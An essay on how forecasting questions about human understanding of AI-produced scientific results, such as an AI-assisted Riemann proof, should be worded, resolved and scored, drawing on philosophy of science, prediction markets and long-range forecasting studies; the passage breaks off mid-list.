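Some philosophers thought understanding was too subjective to define. Krenn and colleagues recount that Carl Hempel, who did much of the early work on scientific explanation, considered it a psychological by-product of science. Lord Kelvin's test of understanding something in physics was whether he could make a mechanical model of it, while Erwin Schrödinger emphasised being able to visualise it. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks regard models and pictures as tools for understanding, and define understanding by what people can do with a theory.

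De Regt later worked on ways to measure understanding with Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They start from two of de Regt's criteria:

- Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, does not contradict itself and rests on an intelligible theory.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in a qualitative way, "without performing exact calculations".

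Suppose a sealed tin of air is sitting beside a fire. A physicist who knows that air is made of moving molecules can reason that the heat will make them move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure will rise. The physicist can also work out that a leak would let molecules escape and relieve the pressure. An AI system might predict the pressure to six decimal places, but a person with only that number couldn't work out what a leak would do.

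A theory may be intelligible to one group of scientists and opaque to another, so "humans understand it" has no definite meaning unless the forecasting question says which humans. De Regt also doesn't require the theory to be strictly true, because scientists learn a great deal from simplified models and from theories they later replace. A resolver using this account in 2035 could therefore rule that pharmacologists understand an AI-designed drug, and the ruling could stand even if they found a better theory in 2050.

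De Regt developed his account for phenomena and evidence, so a question writer has to adapt it for proofs. One way is to ask number theorists to predict, before working through the details, what would happen if part of the argument changed. For example, would the bound become weaker or fail completely if the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof were half as long? Someone who could answer only by running Lean would not understand the bound in de Regt's sense.

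### Passing understanding from AI to people

Krenn and colleagues apply these criteria to AI, which they think can contribute to understanding in three roles:

- As a computational microscope, it shows people something that experiments can't reach. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it.
- As a source of inspiration, it produces a surprising idea that people then explain and generalise, as in Krenn's work on entanglement.
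- As an agent of understanding, it does the explaining and generalising itself. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues found no examples of this, either in the literature or among the scientists they surveyed.

A question about whether AI "produces" understanding has to specify which of these roles count. If inspiration counts, the answer has been yes since at least 2017, when physicists published the entanglement principle. If only an agent of understanding counts, whoever resolves the question needs a way to recognise one.

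Krenn and colleagues propose a test of scientific understanding. A teacher, either a person or an AI system, explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding.

They believe that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it to a person, however far its understanding goes beyond what experts know. A forecaster can't build that assumption into a question, because doing so would decide in advance whether people can keep up with AI. The forecaster also needs to know whether the person understands, whereas the test assesses the machine.

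Barman and colleagues find three more problems with the test. An excellent teacher could fail because the student learns badly. A teacher and student who were wrong in the same way could pass, since their explanations would be equally bad. Referees could also disagree, because the test doesn't define a good explanation or specify the situations in which to ask for one.

In their replacement, the student takes one test before learning from the teacher and another afterward, with different questions on the same material. The improvement measures how much the teacher conveyed. A separate test measures what the teacher understands.

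This works better for forecasting, but the criteria should use the final score instead of the improvement. Suppose a group of number theorists scores 35% on a test about an AI proof, spends a month with an AI tutor and then scores 75%. A second group goes from 5% to 45%. Both improved by 40 points, but the second group still can't answer most of the questions.

### A benchmark for scientific understanding

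Barman and colleagues first posted their proposal in 2023. They called for a Scientific Understanding Benchmark, a shared collection of tests that experts in each field would write for people, AI systems and people using AI. It would ask three kinds of questions:

- What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron.
- Why-questions ask for explanations, such as why both hedgehogs and bears hibernate.
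- What-if questions ask how things would be different under other conditions, such as how a weight on a spring would move if the spring were stiffer, or if it broke.

The spring shows why the third kind is useful. Each bounce of the weight takes 2π√(*m*/*k*), where *m* is the weight's mass and *k* is the spring's stiffness. A student who has memorised the formula can calculate that a spring four times as stiff halves the time. But the formula doesn't cover broken springs. To work out what would happen if the spring broke, the student has to know that the weight bounces only because the spring keeps pulling it back.

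Why-questions test whether people can explain a result, and what-if questions test whether they can use it in new cases and see where it fails. Barman and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of degree, so a yes/no forecasting question would also need a pass mark. They admit that experts may not agree on one.

Nobody seems to have finished the benchmark. A search in December 2026 found only a follow-up for fundamental physics, *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework and some example questions. Physicists would rate each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for how surprising its answer is, and three other experts would check it. The framework is meant for scoring AI models. Its designers acknowledge that comparing models with people is hard, because both would need the same information.

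The examples also show how easily a test can fail to measure understanding. One multiple-choice question is why the Higgs boson decays mostly into b quarks. A student could choose the correct answer, that the top quark is too heavy, by ruling out the other three. A what-if question would reveal more, such as whether a Higgs boson three times as heavy would still decay mostly into b quarks. It would not, because the Higgs interacts more strongly with heavier particles and would then have enough energy to produce them. Four AI models answered all four of the short example questions correctly, so these questions can't show which model understands more physics.

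### Choices that the wording has to fix

Without a finished benchmark to refer to, a question writer has to make at least five choices:

- Who must understand the result? It could be one expert, most of a field or the public. Heidari and Mohseni argue that no individual holds scientific understanding, which favours asking about a field. For the Riemann proof, though, "most number theorists" might never be true, because most of them work on other things.
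- How much must they understand? Following each step is easier than explaining why the proof works, and extending it to a new problem is usually harder still.
- What help may they have from AI? A sensible rule would let people learn from an AI system's explanations but not consult it while they show what they have learned.
- By when? The criteria should state whether the deadline applies to the understanding itself or to the evidence for it. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses the date when somebody posts a valid proof, and stays open long afterwards in case of disputes. Understanding has no posting date, so the writer has to choose something like the date of a test.
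- Who judges? The resolver could be the writer of the question, a panel or an outside body such as a journal.

The writer also has to specify which results count. Suppose people had a 1% chance of ever understanding each of the 377 results that Torres counts in OpenAI's October release, and that these chances were independent. The chance that they would understand at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁷⁷, or about 98%. A question about whether people will understand "an AI result" would therefore be almost certain to resolve yes, even if they understood hardly any of the results. To learn about a typical result, the writer could draw 20 at random before forecasting opens and ask how many of them specialists will understand.

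### Five ways to measure understanding

A question writer can choose among several kinds of evidence, each of which can produce a false yes or a false no.

| Measure | How it can give a false yes | How it can give a false no |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | The judges accept an explanation that is clear but wrong | The judges know the wrong specialism or set too high a standard |
| Journal acceptance | Referees approve a paper because Lean has checked the result | Specialists understand the result years before a journal publishes it |
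| Survey of a field | People think they understand more than they do | Most respondents work on other topics |
| Test on new problems | People learn a method that works without knowing why | The problems are too hard, or the people who understand don't take part |
| Prize | The judges reward a correct or useful result that nobody can explain | The rules impose a delay, or people dispute who deserves the credit |

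Journal acceptance is easy to check but is weak evidence of understanding. A journal published Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture even though most specialists reject the argument. With the Riemann proof, a referee might reasonably recommend a paper without being able to follow the bound, because the theorem is certainly true.

Surveys are vulnerable to the illusions of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe. Suppose 40 of 200 number theorists understand a proof. In a survey, 90% of those 40 say they understand it, but so do 25% of the other 160. That makes 36 true claims and 40 false ones, so the survey result is 38% when the real figure is 20%. A forecasting question that required a third of the field to understand the proof would wrongly resolve yes. Asking people to explain the hardest step in a paragraph before they answer would probably remove many of the false claims.

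A test on new problems comes closest to measuring understanding directly, as long as it asks for explanations as well as answers. The chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero found better moves, but that didn't show they could explain those moves. The greater difficulty is that few senior mathematicians would agree to take such a test, and those who did might not be typical.

Prizes differ greatly in what they reward. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape without explaining how it folds. Treating that Nobel as a sign of human understanding would therefore have been a mistake. The Clay prize is stricter. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that a computer check alone won't earn it. Because the Clay prize has a waiting period,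 it is more likely to miss human understanding that exists than to indicate understanding that doesn't.

A panel is the most flexible measure because its members can ask follow-up questions, but they have to check correctness as well as clarity. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written for people to read. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours. A panel that judged only readability might have preferred Masullo's draft to 17 million lines of correct code.

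### The fine print of existing questions

Some existing questions are nearly about understanding, but their criteria often measure something else. Manifold's *When will David Deutsch concede that AI can engage in hypothesis generation?* is about whether AI can create explanations. Deutsch has argued that this takes a creativity that current AI systems lack. He thinks good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details spoils them.

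An AI system wrote the description of this question, and in May 2026 only three people had traded on it. The median date was November 2028. Several of its rules could produce misleading answers:

- Deutsch has to concede the point in public. If he changed his mind and never mentioned it, the question would resolve no, as it would if he died first.
- A statement about "near-future AI" would count, even if Deutsch still thought that no existing system could do it.
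- Deutsch could also trigger a yes by saying that generating hypotheses doesn't require hard-to-vary explanations. He would then have lowered his standard for a hypothesis without thinking any better of AI.

The five yearly probabilities, from 2026 to 2030, also add up to about 100%. That leaves almost no probability that Deutsch never concedes, although the rules allow for that outcome.

The one-line criteria for Manifold's *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* exclude obscure theorems and technical tasks and require work worthy of a Nobel Prize. The question stood at 86% in September 2025. Traders had asked whether AlphaFold counted, and one suggested resolving the question yes if AlphaFold won a Nobel. It did, and the question was still open almost a year later. One trader's comment suggests that the creator had ruled out AlphaFold's progress so far, but the criteria don't mention this.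 They also don't settle whether the Riemann proof counts, since it is far from obscure but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

Questions about the Riemann hypothesis have more detailed rules, but these differ on what an AI system has to do. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* would have resolved yes even if a person found the proof and an AI model only wrote it out. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* required strong evidence that OpenAI made the discovery. It also let the resolver extend the deadline if OpenAI had published a proof in time but nobody yet knew whether it was valid. A question about understanding could use a similar rule, since judges may need months to examine people who learned a proof just before the deadline.

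Manifold's question on whether a human or an AI model will solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 counts a proof only if it is peer reviewed, published in a prestigious journal and recognised by leading experts. Leading experts recognised the Riemann proof as valid within days, but no journal has published it. If one does in time, the resolver will have to choose between "AI model", for a proof that AI found mostly independently, and "human-AI collaboration". Torres describes months of expert-guided work by Alpöge and Claude, which points to a collaboration. In February 2026, traders put "human-AI collaboration" at 20% and "AI model" at 3%.

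They put "no proof" at 75%, although anyone who bought it and was right would only have got their stake back. None of the criteria require anyone to understand the proof, since experts can recognise it as valid because Lean has checked it.

Rules about AI's independence can be even harder to apply. Manifold's market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. It requires either a journal paper or a submission that the Clay Mathematics Institute has officially accepted, and it bars people from adding any new mathematical insights. Alpöge steered Claude towards the right setting for the Riemann proof, and whoever resolved the market would have to decide whether that was a new mathematical insight.

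The history of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is also complicated. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about his progress with Alpöge. They were building on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, and Buckmaster also described his interactions with OpenAI. A resolver would need to find out whether any of these people's ideas had contributed to OpenAI's proof, and the answer would not show whether anyone understands the proof.

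Creators of prediction markets sometimes change the rules after trading begins. On Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, the creator added details about how original the philosophy had to be. One trader objected that this changed the criteria quite a bit, sold a "yes" position and bought "no". The creator of Manifold's *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?* added that the market would also resolve yes if an algorithm searching telescope data found a few strange objects that led physicists to abandon an established theory. In that case, AI would provide only the inspiration, and physicists would still have to come up with the explanation.

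A question can also end without an answer. Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021) was about forecasting on Metaculus itself. It opened in April 2021 and was due to close at the end of 2299. In March 2025, the median among 172 forecasters was 2031. By the time Metaculus annulled the question, it had 185 forecasters and a median of August 2032. The question's page gives no reason for the annulment, and a search elsewhere found none.

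The question's title doesn't specify which humans the program must beat, or on how many questions. Metaculus has narrower questions that specify the opponent and the contest more clearly. One, on whether an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030, stood at 98% among 174 forecasters. Forecasters may have thought that being "better than humans" required much more than winning a tournament, or the forecast on the annulled question may have been out of date. Either way, nobody will receive a score for at least four years of forecasts.

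### Three versions of one question

"Will AI produce meaningful scientific understanding for humans by 2035?" sounds like a reasonable forecasting question, but it leaves all five choices open. Here are three precise versions:

1. By the end of 2035, will anyone publish an outline of how a proof found largely by AI reaches its conclusion, once people or a proof checker have confirmed that the proof is correct?
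2. By the end of 2035, will five specialists who did not help to find a particular AI result each score at least 80% on a test about it? They may learn from any source, including AI, but must take the test without AI. Three judges, named before forecasting opens, will write ten questions about why the result holds and what would happen if parts of it were different.
3. By the end of 2035, will a refereed paper use the central idea of an AI result to prove something new? AI may help to write the paper, but its authors must be people who did not help to find the original result, and they must state that they worked out how to apply the idea themselves.

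The first version would already resolve as yes because of the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof, and Rubinstein's guide covers the whole argument, though it lists what remains to be written up. A resolver might hesitate over "found largely by AI", since Mowshowitz devotes a section to how much Alpöge mattered. But Alpöge's own account that Claude far outpaced him near the end would probably be enough to meet that condition.

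If the deadline for the second version were today, it would resolve as no for the Riemann proof. Nobody has set such a test, and specialists would probably fail one. Suppose four of the ten questions were about why the bound holds. A number theorist who had mastered every published account could answer only the other six, scoring 60%. Alpöge would be ineligible, having helped find the proof.

The third version would also resolve no today, but it could soon lead to a dispute. Axiom Math's extension of the proof is still a preprint. If a journal accepts it in 2027, the resolver will have to determine whether people or the company's AI systems worked out how to apply the idea. The question resolves yes if people did, but if the AI systems did, the paper isn't evidence that people understand the idea.

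The choice of result also matters for the second version. If the question allowed any AI result, Claude's five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem might settle it as soon as somebody set a test. Anyone asking whether people can understand very difficult results should therefore name the Riemann proof in the criteria.

### When precise wording measures the wrong thing

The first version is the easiest to resolve and the least informative. The second is closest to what most people mean by understanding, but it depends on judges writing good questions and specialists agreeing to answer them. Making a question more precise often makes it less informative, because the easiest events to check, such as a publication, are only loosely connected with understanding. *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (Ahart, 2026) quotes a warning that a market may reflect only "the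 way a contract happens to be written".

One remedy is to ask several questions about the same result. For the Riemann proof, forecasters could predict whether a journal will publish it, whether five specialists will pass a test on it and whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will award the prize, all by the end of 2032. If they give 90% for publication and 60% for the test, their forecasts imply at least a 30% chance that a journal publishes the proof without five specialists passing the test. That difference is a rough forecast of acceptance without understanding.

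Comparing the answers later would also help explain why they differed. If specialists passed the test but the institute did not award the prize, the likely cause would be the institute's rules or a dispute over credit. If a journal published the proof but nobody could pass the test, the referees probably relied on Lean.

Another remedy is to keep a broad question and name a panel to judge it. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* does this for a $1,000 bet between its creator and Geby Jaff, the founder of the company Archivara. Three judges will read the top 20 AI research papers from December 2026 and decide whether an AI agent did the research for each one after a person gave it a single goal. As a guide, they will consider whether fewer than ten short instructions could sum up everything the person contributed. The question resolves yes if at least ten papers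 qualify.

The creator is betting on "no" but has promised to follow the judges' votes. In March 2026, the page still listed two of the three judges as "TBD" and didn't explain how to choose the top 20 papers, so traders were predicting votes on papers that hadn't been selected.

A panel on human understanding would need firmer arrangements, since judges may retire or change their minds before a question about 2035 resolves. The question writer could name all the judges and their replacements in advance, and require them to publish their reasons. AI systems might take over some of the work. On Metaculus, 62 forecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will be resolving questions on the site by 2030. An AI resolver could easily check whether a journal had published a paper, but it would have to question people to judge whether they understood it.

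The judges could also rule on some old cases before forecasting opens. They might start with the four-colour theorem, whose strategy people understand although a computer checks the cases, and the classification of finite simple groups, which specialists understand collectively but not individually. If the judges decide that people understand the four-colour theorem, forecasters will know that a good overview is enough and can raise their estimates for the Riemann proof. Otherwise, they will know that somebody has to explain the bound.

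## How forecasters estimate distant dates and how well they have done

Once judges have decided what counts as understanding, forecasters still have to estimate how likely it is. One common method is to break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities, as in the potato blight example. Consider the chance that by the end of 2035, materials scientists will be able to use a new principle that AI discovered, such as a rule for which ceramics resist cracking. A forecaster might split this into three steps, all with the same deadline:

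1. AI finds such a principle. The forecaster gives this a 95% chance, since any one of many principles would do.
2. If AI finds one, a person or an AI system writes a readable account of why it holds. The forecaster gives this 70%.
3. If there is a readable account, materials scientists learn to apply the principle to new ceramics. The forecaster gives this 80%.

The chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 53%.

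Writing out the estimate shows which news should change it. If AI finds a suitable principle, the 95% becomes 100%, but the overall chance rises only to 56%. If the forecaster learns that AI systems explain their findings badly and cuts the 70% to 40%, the overall chance falls to 30%.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Forecasters can easily forget this and estimate each step on its own. Suppose AI's explanations are equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, a readable account is 90% likely and scientists are 95% likely to be able to apply it. If they are poor, the figures are 50% and 65%. The averages are 70% and 80%, and multiplying them gives a 56% chance that both steps happen. The correct figure is 59% (half of 0.9 × 0.95 plus half of 0.5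 × 0.65), because good explanations make both steps more likely.

The chance of one step can also depend on when an earlier step happens. The forecaster's 70% might combine an 85% chance of a readable account if AI finds the principle by 2030 with a 25% chance if AI finds it later. If 2031 arrives without a discovery, the forecaster has to use the 25%. Even if AI is still 80% likely to find the principle, the overall chance is only 16% (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8).

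A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Scientists might work out the principle from AI's predictions without anyone writing an account of it first. If they did so in 20% of the cases where no account appears, the overall chance would rise from 53% to 59%. Adding more steps makes such omissions worse. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, so a forecaster can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing enough things that could go wrong.

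### How a superforecaster approached the Millennium problems

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes how he worked through a forecasting question. The institute asked several hundred AI experts and a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in past tournaments, for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

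Mayland began with the question's wording, which counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the solution. The institute waits two years after publication, so a "yes" by the end of 2027 would have required publication by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2%.

To get a base rate, Mayland reckoned that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, which had been open for about 100 years on average. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of solving one of the remaining six is about 0.9% a year, or 4% over five years. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, ten times as high.

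The biggest reason for the difference was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. He also did a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and looks for the most likely reason. He concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating AI's progress than overestimating it.

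Mayland gave 80% for 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% for that year among its 339 experts. For 2030, the medians for experts and superforecasters were both about 20%, half of Mayland's figure for that year.

Hassabis was roughly right about the date, though OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, by September 2026. The question about 2027 will still almost certainly resolve "no" because of the waiting period. Anyone who gave "yes" a low probability will get a good score, including people who thought AI was decades away from proving such theorems.

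### From a median date to a yearly chance

Many long-range forecasts are dates, so forecasters need a way to convert them into probabilities. Just before the Riemann proof appeared, the Metaculus median for a proof was around 2035, about nine years away. If the chance of a proof is the same every day, the chance that nobody has found one halves every nine years, so after *t* years it is 2^(−*t*/9). After one year it is 92.6%, which leaves a 7.4% chance of a proof within the year. The same formula gives a 0.84% chance within 40 days. Dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by nine is quicker and gives a rate of 7.7% a year, slightly higher than the exact chance.

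Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the chance stayed at 0.05% every 40 days, the median date for a solution would be about 150 years away.

But the rate was not constant, because AI was improving quickly. Suppose the yearly rate doubles every year and the median is nine years away. The nine yearly rates are then in the proportions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, which add up to 511. The first year gets 1/511 of the total of 0.693, or about 0.14%, and 40 days get about 0.015%. Claude's 0.05% would then have been too high. A median of 2035 is compatible with both a constant rate and a doubling one, so forecasters who want a short-range probability have to estimate it directly.

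The better criticism of Claude's forecast is that it was far too confident, given how fast things were changing. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof covers 41 days, from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November. Outsiders had little warning. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, published before the proof, reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis, although Claude had just made a major advance on the distribution of primes.

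Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence that somebody might already have a proof. People rarely ask about a 40-day window for a problem that has been open since 1859. If they are 20 times as likely to ask when a proof is about to appear, hearing the question should raise a 0.84% chance of a proof in that window to about 14%.

The chance that people will come to understand a result in a given year, if they have not already, also changes over time, but in a different pattern. It is close to zero on the day of the announcement, rises as specialists hold seminars and write guides, and may fall when they move on to other work. For example, it might be 5% in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, 15% in the fourth and 5% in each later year. The median time to understanding would then fall in the fourth year, and the chance of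 understanding within ten years would be 67%. Someone who knew only the median and assumed the same chance every year would put the ten-year figure at more than 80%.

### Evidence from 25-year forecasts

Few people have tested forecasts that span decades, because the answers take so long to arrive. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997 as a minor part of a larger project. After the last deadlines passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

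Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. To give the forecasters a reasonable chance, Tetlock and colleagues used only slow-moving subjects, where 5% to 25% of cases changed over 25 years.

Nuclear specialists did better than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power by a deadline, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists also beat a rule that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Expertise did not help on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two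 and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 67% chance of happening within 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵), but many forecasters stayed too close to their first number. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic.

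Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. There were few forecasters, they had about a minute for each country, and the probability scale was so coarse that 65% of their answers were zero. The questions were fairly easy and covered a calm period. The study shows that forecasting skill over 25 years is possible on some subjects, but not that it is common.

Older forecasts could provide more evidence if they were easier to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a track record of forecasts over ten years or more and found that most were hard to learn from, partly because of their wording. One forecaster predicted in 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. But another predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988,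 without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1980 one forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Muehlhauser's sources didn't give a count for that year. Most forecasters never stated a probability, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. Often there was no simple method to compare their forecasts with and no plan to check them, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

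### Are such distant dates beyond forecasting?

Sceptics think these problems go beyond poor record-keeping. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* describes the long-range answers in one tournament as more like opinion polls than forecasts. Even a short-range forecast depends on several conditions, and the essay argues that over longer periods they multiply so fast that accounting for them seems futile. The date when people understand an AI result could depend, for example, on a funding decision in 2029 or on whether a particular student chooses number theory.

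Tetlock and colleagues reply with an analogy from engineering. An engineer can estimate how the risk of a house sliding down a hill depends on the slope, the soil and the severity of storms, even without being able to name the day it will happen. Forecasters likewise don't need to predict every event along the way if they can identify the conditions that make the outcome more or less likely.

This reply works best for things that change slowly. The number of experienced number theorists in 2035 depends largely on who starts a doctorate in the next few years, and universities can count those people. AI's abilities change much faster, so the nuclear forecasts are a poor guide to when AI will prove a particular theorem. The sceptics are probably right that nobody can predict that year reliably, but they have not ruled out useful forecasts of whether understanding is more likely to take three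 years or thirty.

AI may help settle how skilled forecasters can become. AI forecasters have come close to the best human forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that if they stop improving near that level, the best people are probably close to the limit of how predictable the world is, whereas if they keep improving, a better forecaster can predict much of what looks unpredictable today.

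### The record on AI and mathematics

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity that included questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports its first results. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

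These two forecasts look almost equally bad by Brier score, at 0.95 and 0.84. Another common measure, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On this measure, the superforecasters scored 3.8 and the experts 2.5, where lower is better. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so forecasters who treat something as nearly impossible get a very bad score if it happens.

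Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But the forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it turned out to be. Over the whole set of questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

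Metaculus users also expected the next Millennium problem to be solved later than it was. In about November 2025, their median date for the next solution was September 2031, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028. OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem about ten months later. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question by isinlor (2020), stood at 38% among 230 forecasters at that time. On a related question, the median date for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, though only 21 people had answered.

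Mowshowitz shows that the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached about 2035 by November, when the proof appeared. He points out that many Metaculus users don't update their numbers, so the date they actually expected was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. A forecast that moves in the same direction month after month suggests that people are reacting too slowly, because anyone who expects to name an earlier date next month should already be naming it.

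A small crowd's forecast can also move for no good reason. On the Metaculus question about AI independently solving a Millennium problem and publishing its proof, the median was December 2033 with 14 forecasters and December 2035 with 17. The chance of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 26.5%. AI had not become worse at mathematics, and a few new forecasters, or a few people changing their minds, could have caused the whole shift.

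Forecasts over shorter periods did better. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked about the period before July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave a median of 1%, which was sensibly low. On Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), an early median was December 2025. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, although the question also requires the model to be publicly available. These forecasters had seen much more of AI's progress than the people who gave 2.3% in 2022.

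Some people did expect rapid progress. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 AI would write, without detailed guidance and for no more than $100,000, a number theory paper good enough for a leading journal, with the mathematician Daniel Litt as the judge. They also gave a 70% chance that at least four of the seven Millennium problems would be solved by 2040. With the Poincaré, Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, only one more is needed. Their record has started well, but many of their other forecasts will take decades to settle, including a 75% chance of a meaningful two-way conversation with a dolphin or whale before 2040.

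The record is also biased because people can score a forecast of a date only once the event happens, so the earliest scores come from events that arrived early. Those forecasts will tend to look too slow even if the full set is accurate. The Riemann hypothesis has been settled, but nobody can yet say whether Metaculus's median of 2072 for P versus NP was too early or too late. The Olympiad forecast is better evidence because it had a fixed deadline and could have resolved either way.

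### How wording changes the answer

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave very different dates for nearly the same event. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

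An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. They may also have been thinking about when employers would use the machines, although the question was only about what would be possible.

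The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers gave the years by which an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its probability in fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that could do every task, the first method gave a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance in 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

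Respondents to the same survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem, within 27 years, by about 2050. AI did so in about three years. The wording effects, though large, were therefore not the only source of error. The forecast date for machines doing every task was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

A forecast about understanding could vary in the same ways. A number theorist might name 2034 when asked for the year by which colleagues are 50% likely to understand the Riemann proof, but give only a 35% chance when asked how likely this is by the end of 2034. Asking both questions would reveal the inconsistency and let the number theorist reconsider.

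People can also misread a survey's results. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute first presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would describe progress as rapid in 2030, which can be a very different number. For example, an expert might think rapid progress is 10% likely, and expect 80% of the panel to call progress rapid if it happens and 15% to do so if it doesn't. That expert's correct answer is 21.5%, more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress. The institute later corrected its report.

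A question about how many mathematicians will say they understand a proof has the same problem. A forecast of 40% could mean that 40% of them will certainly say so, or that there is a 40% chance that all of them will.

### AI models as forecasters of science

AI systems have become good at general forecasting, although *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of them on Metaculus. Forecasting scientific advances appears to be harder. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They used each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, to separate forecasts from things the model might already know. The models answered four kinds of question:

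- whether an advance would happen by a given date
- which of four methods would achieve it
- how they would try to achieve it themselves
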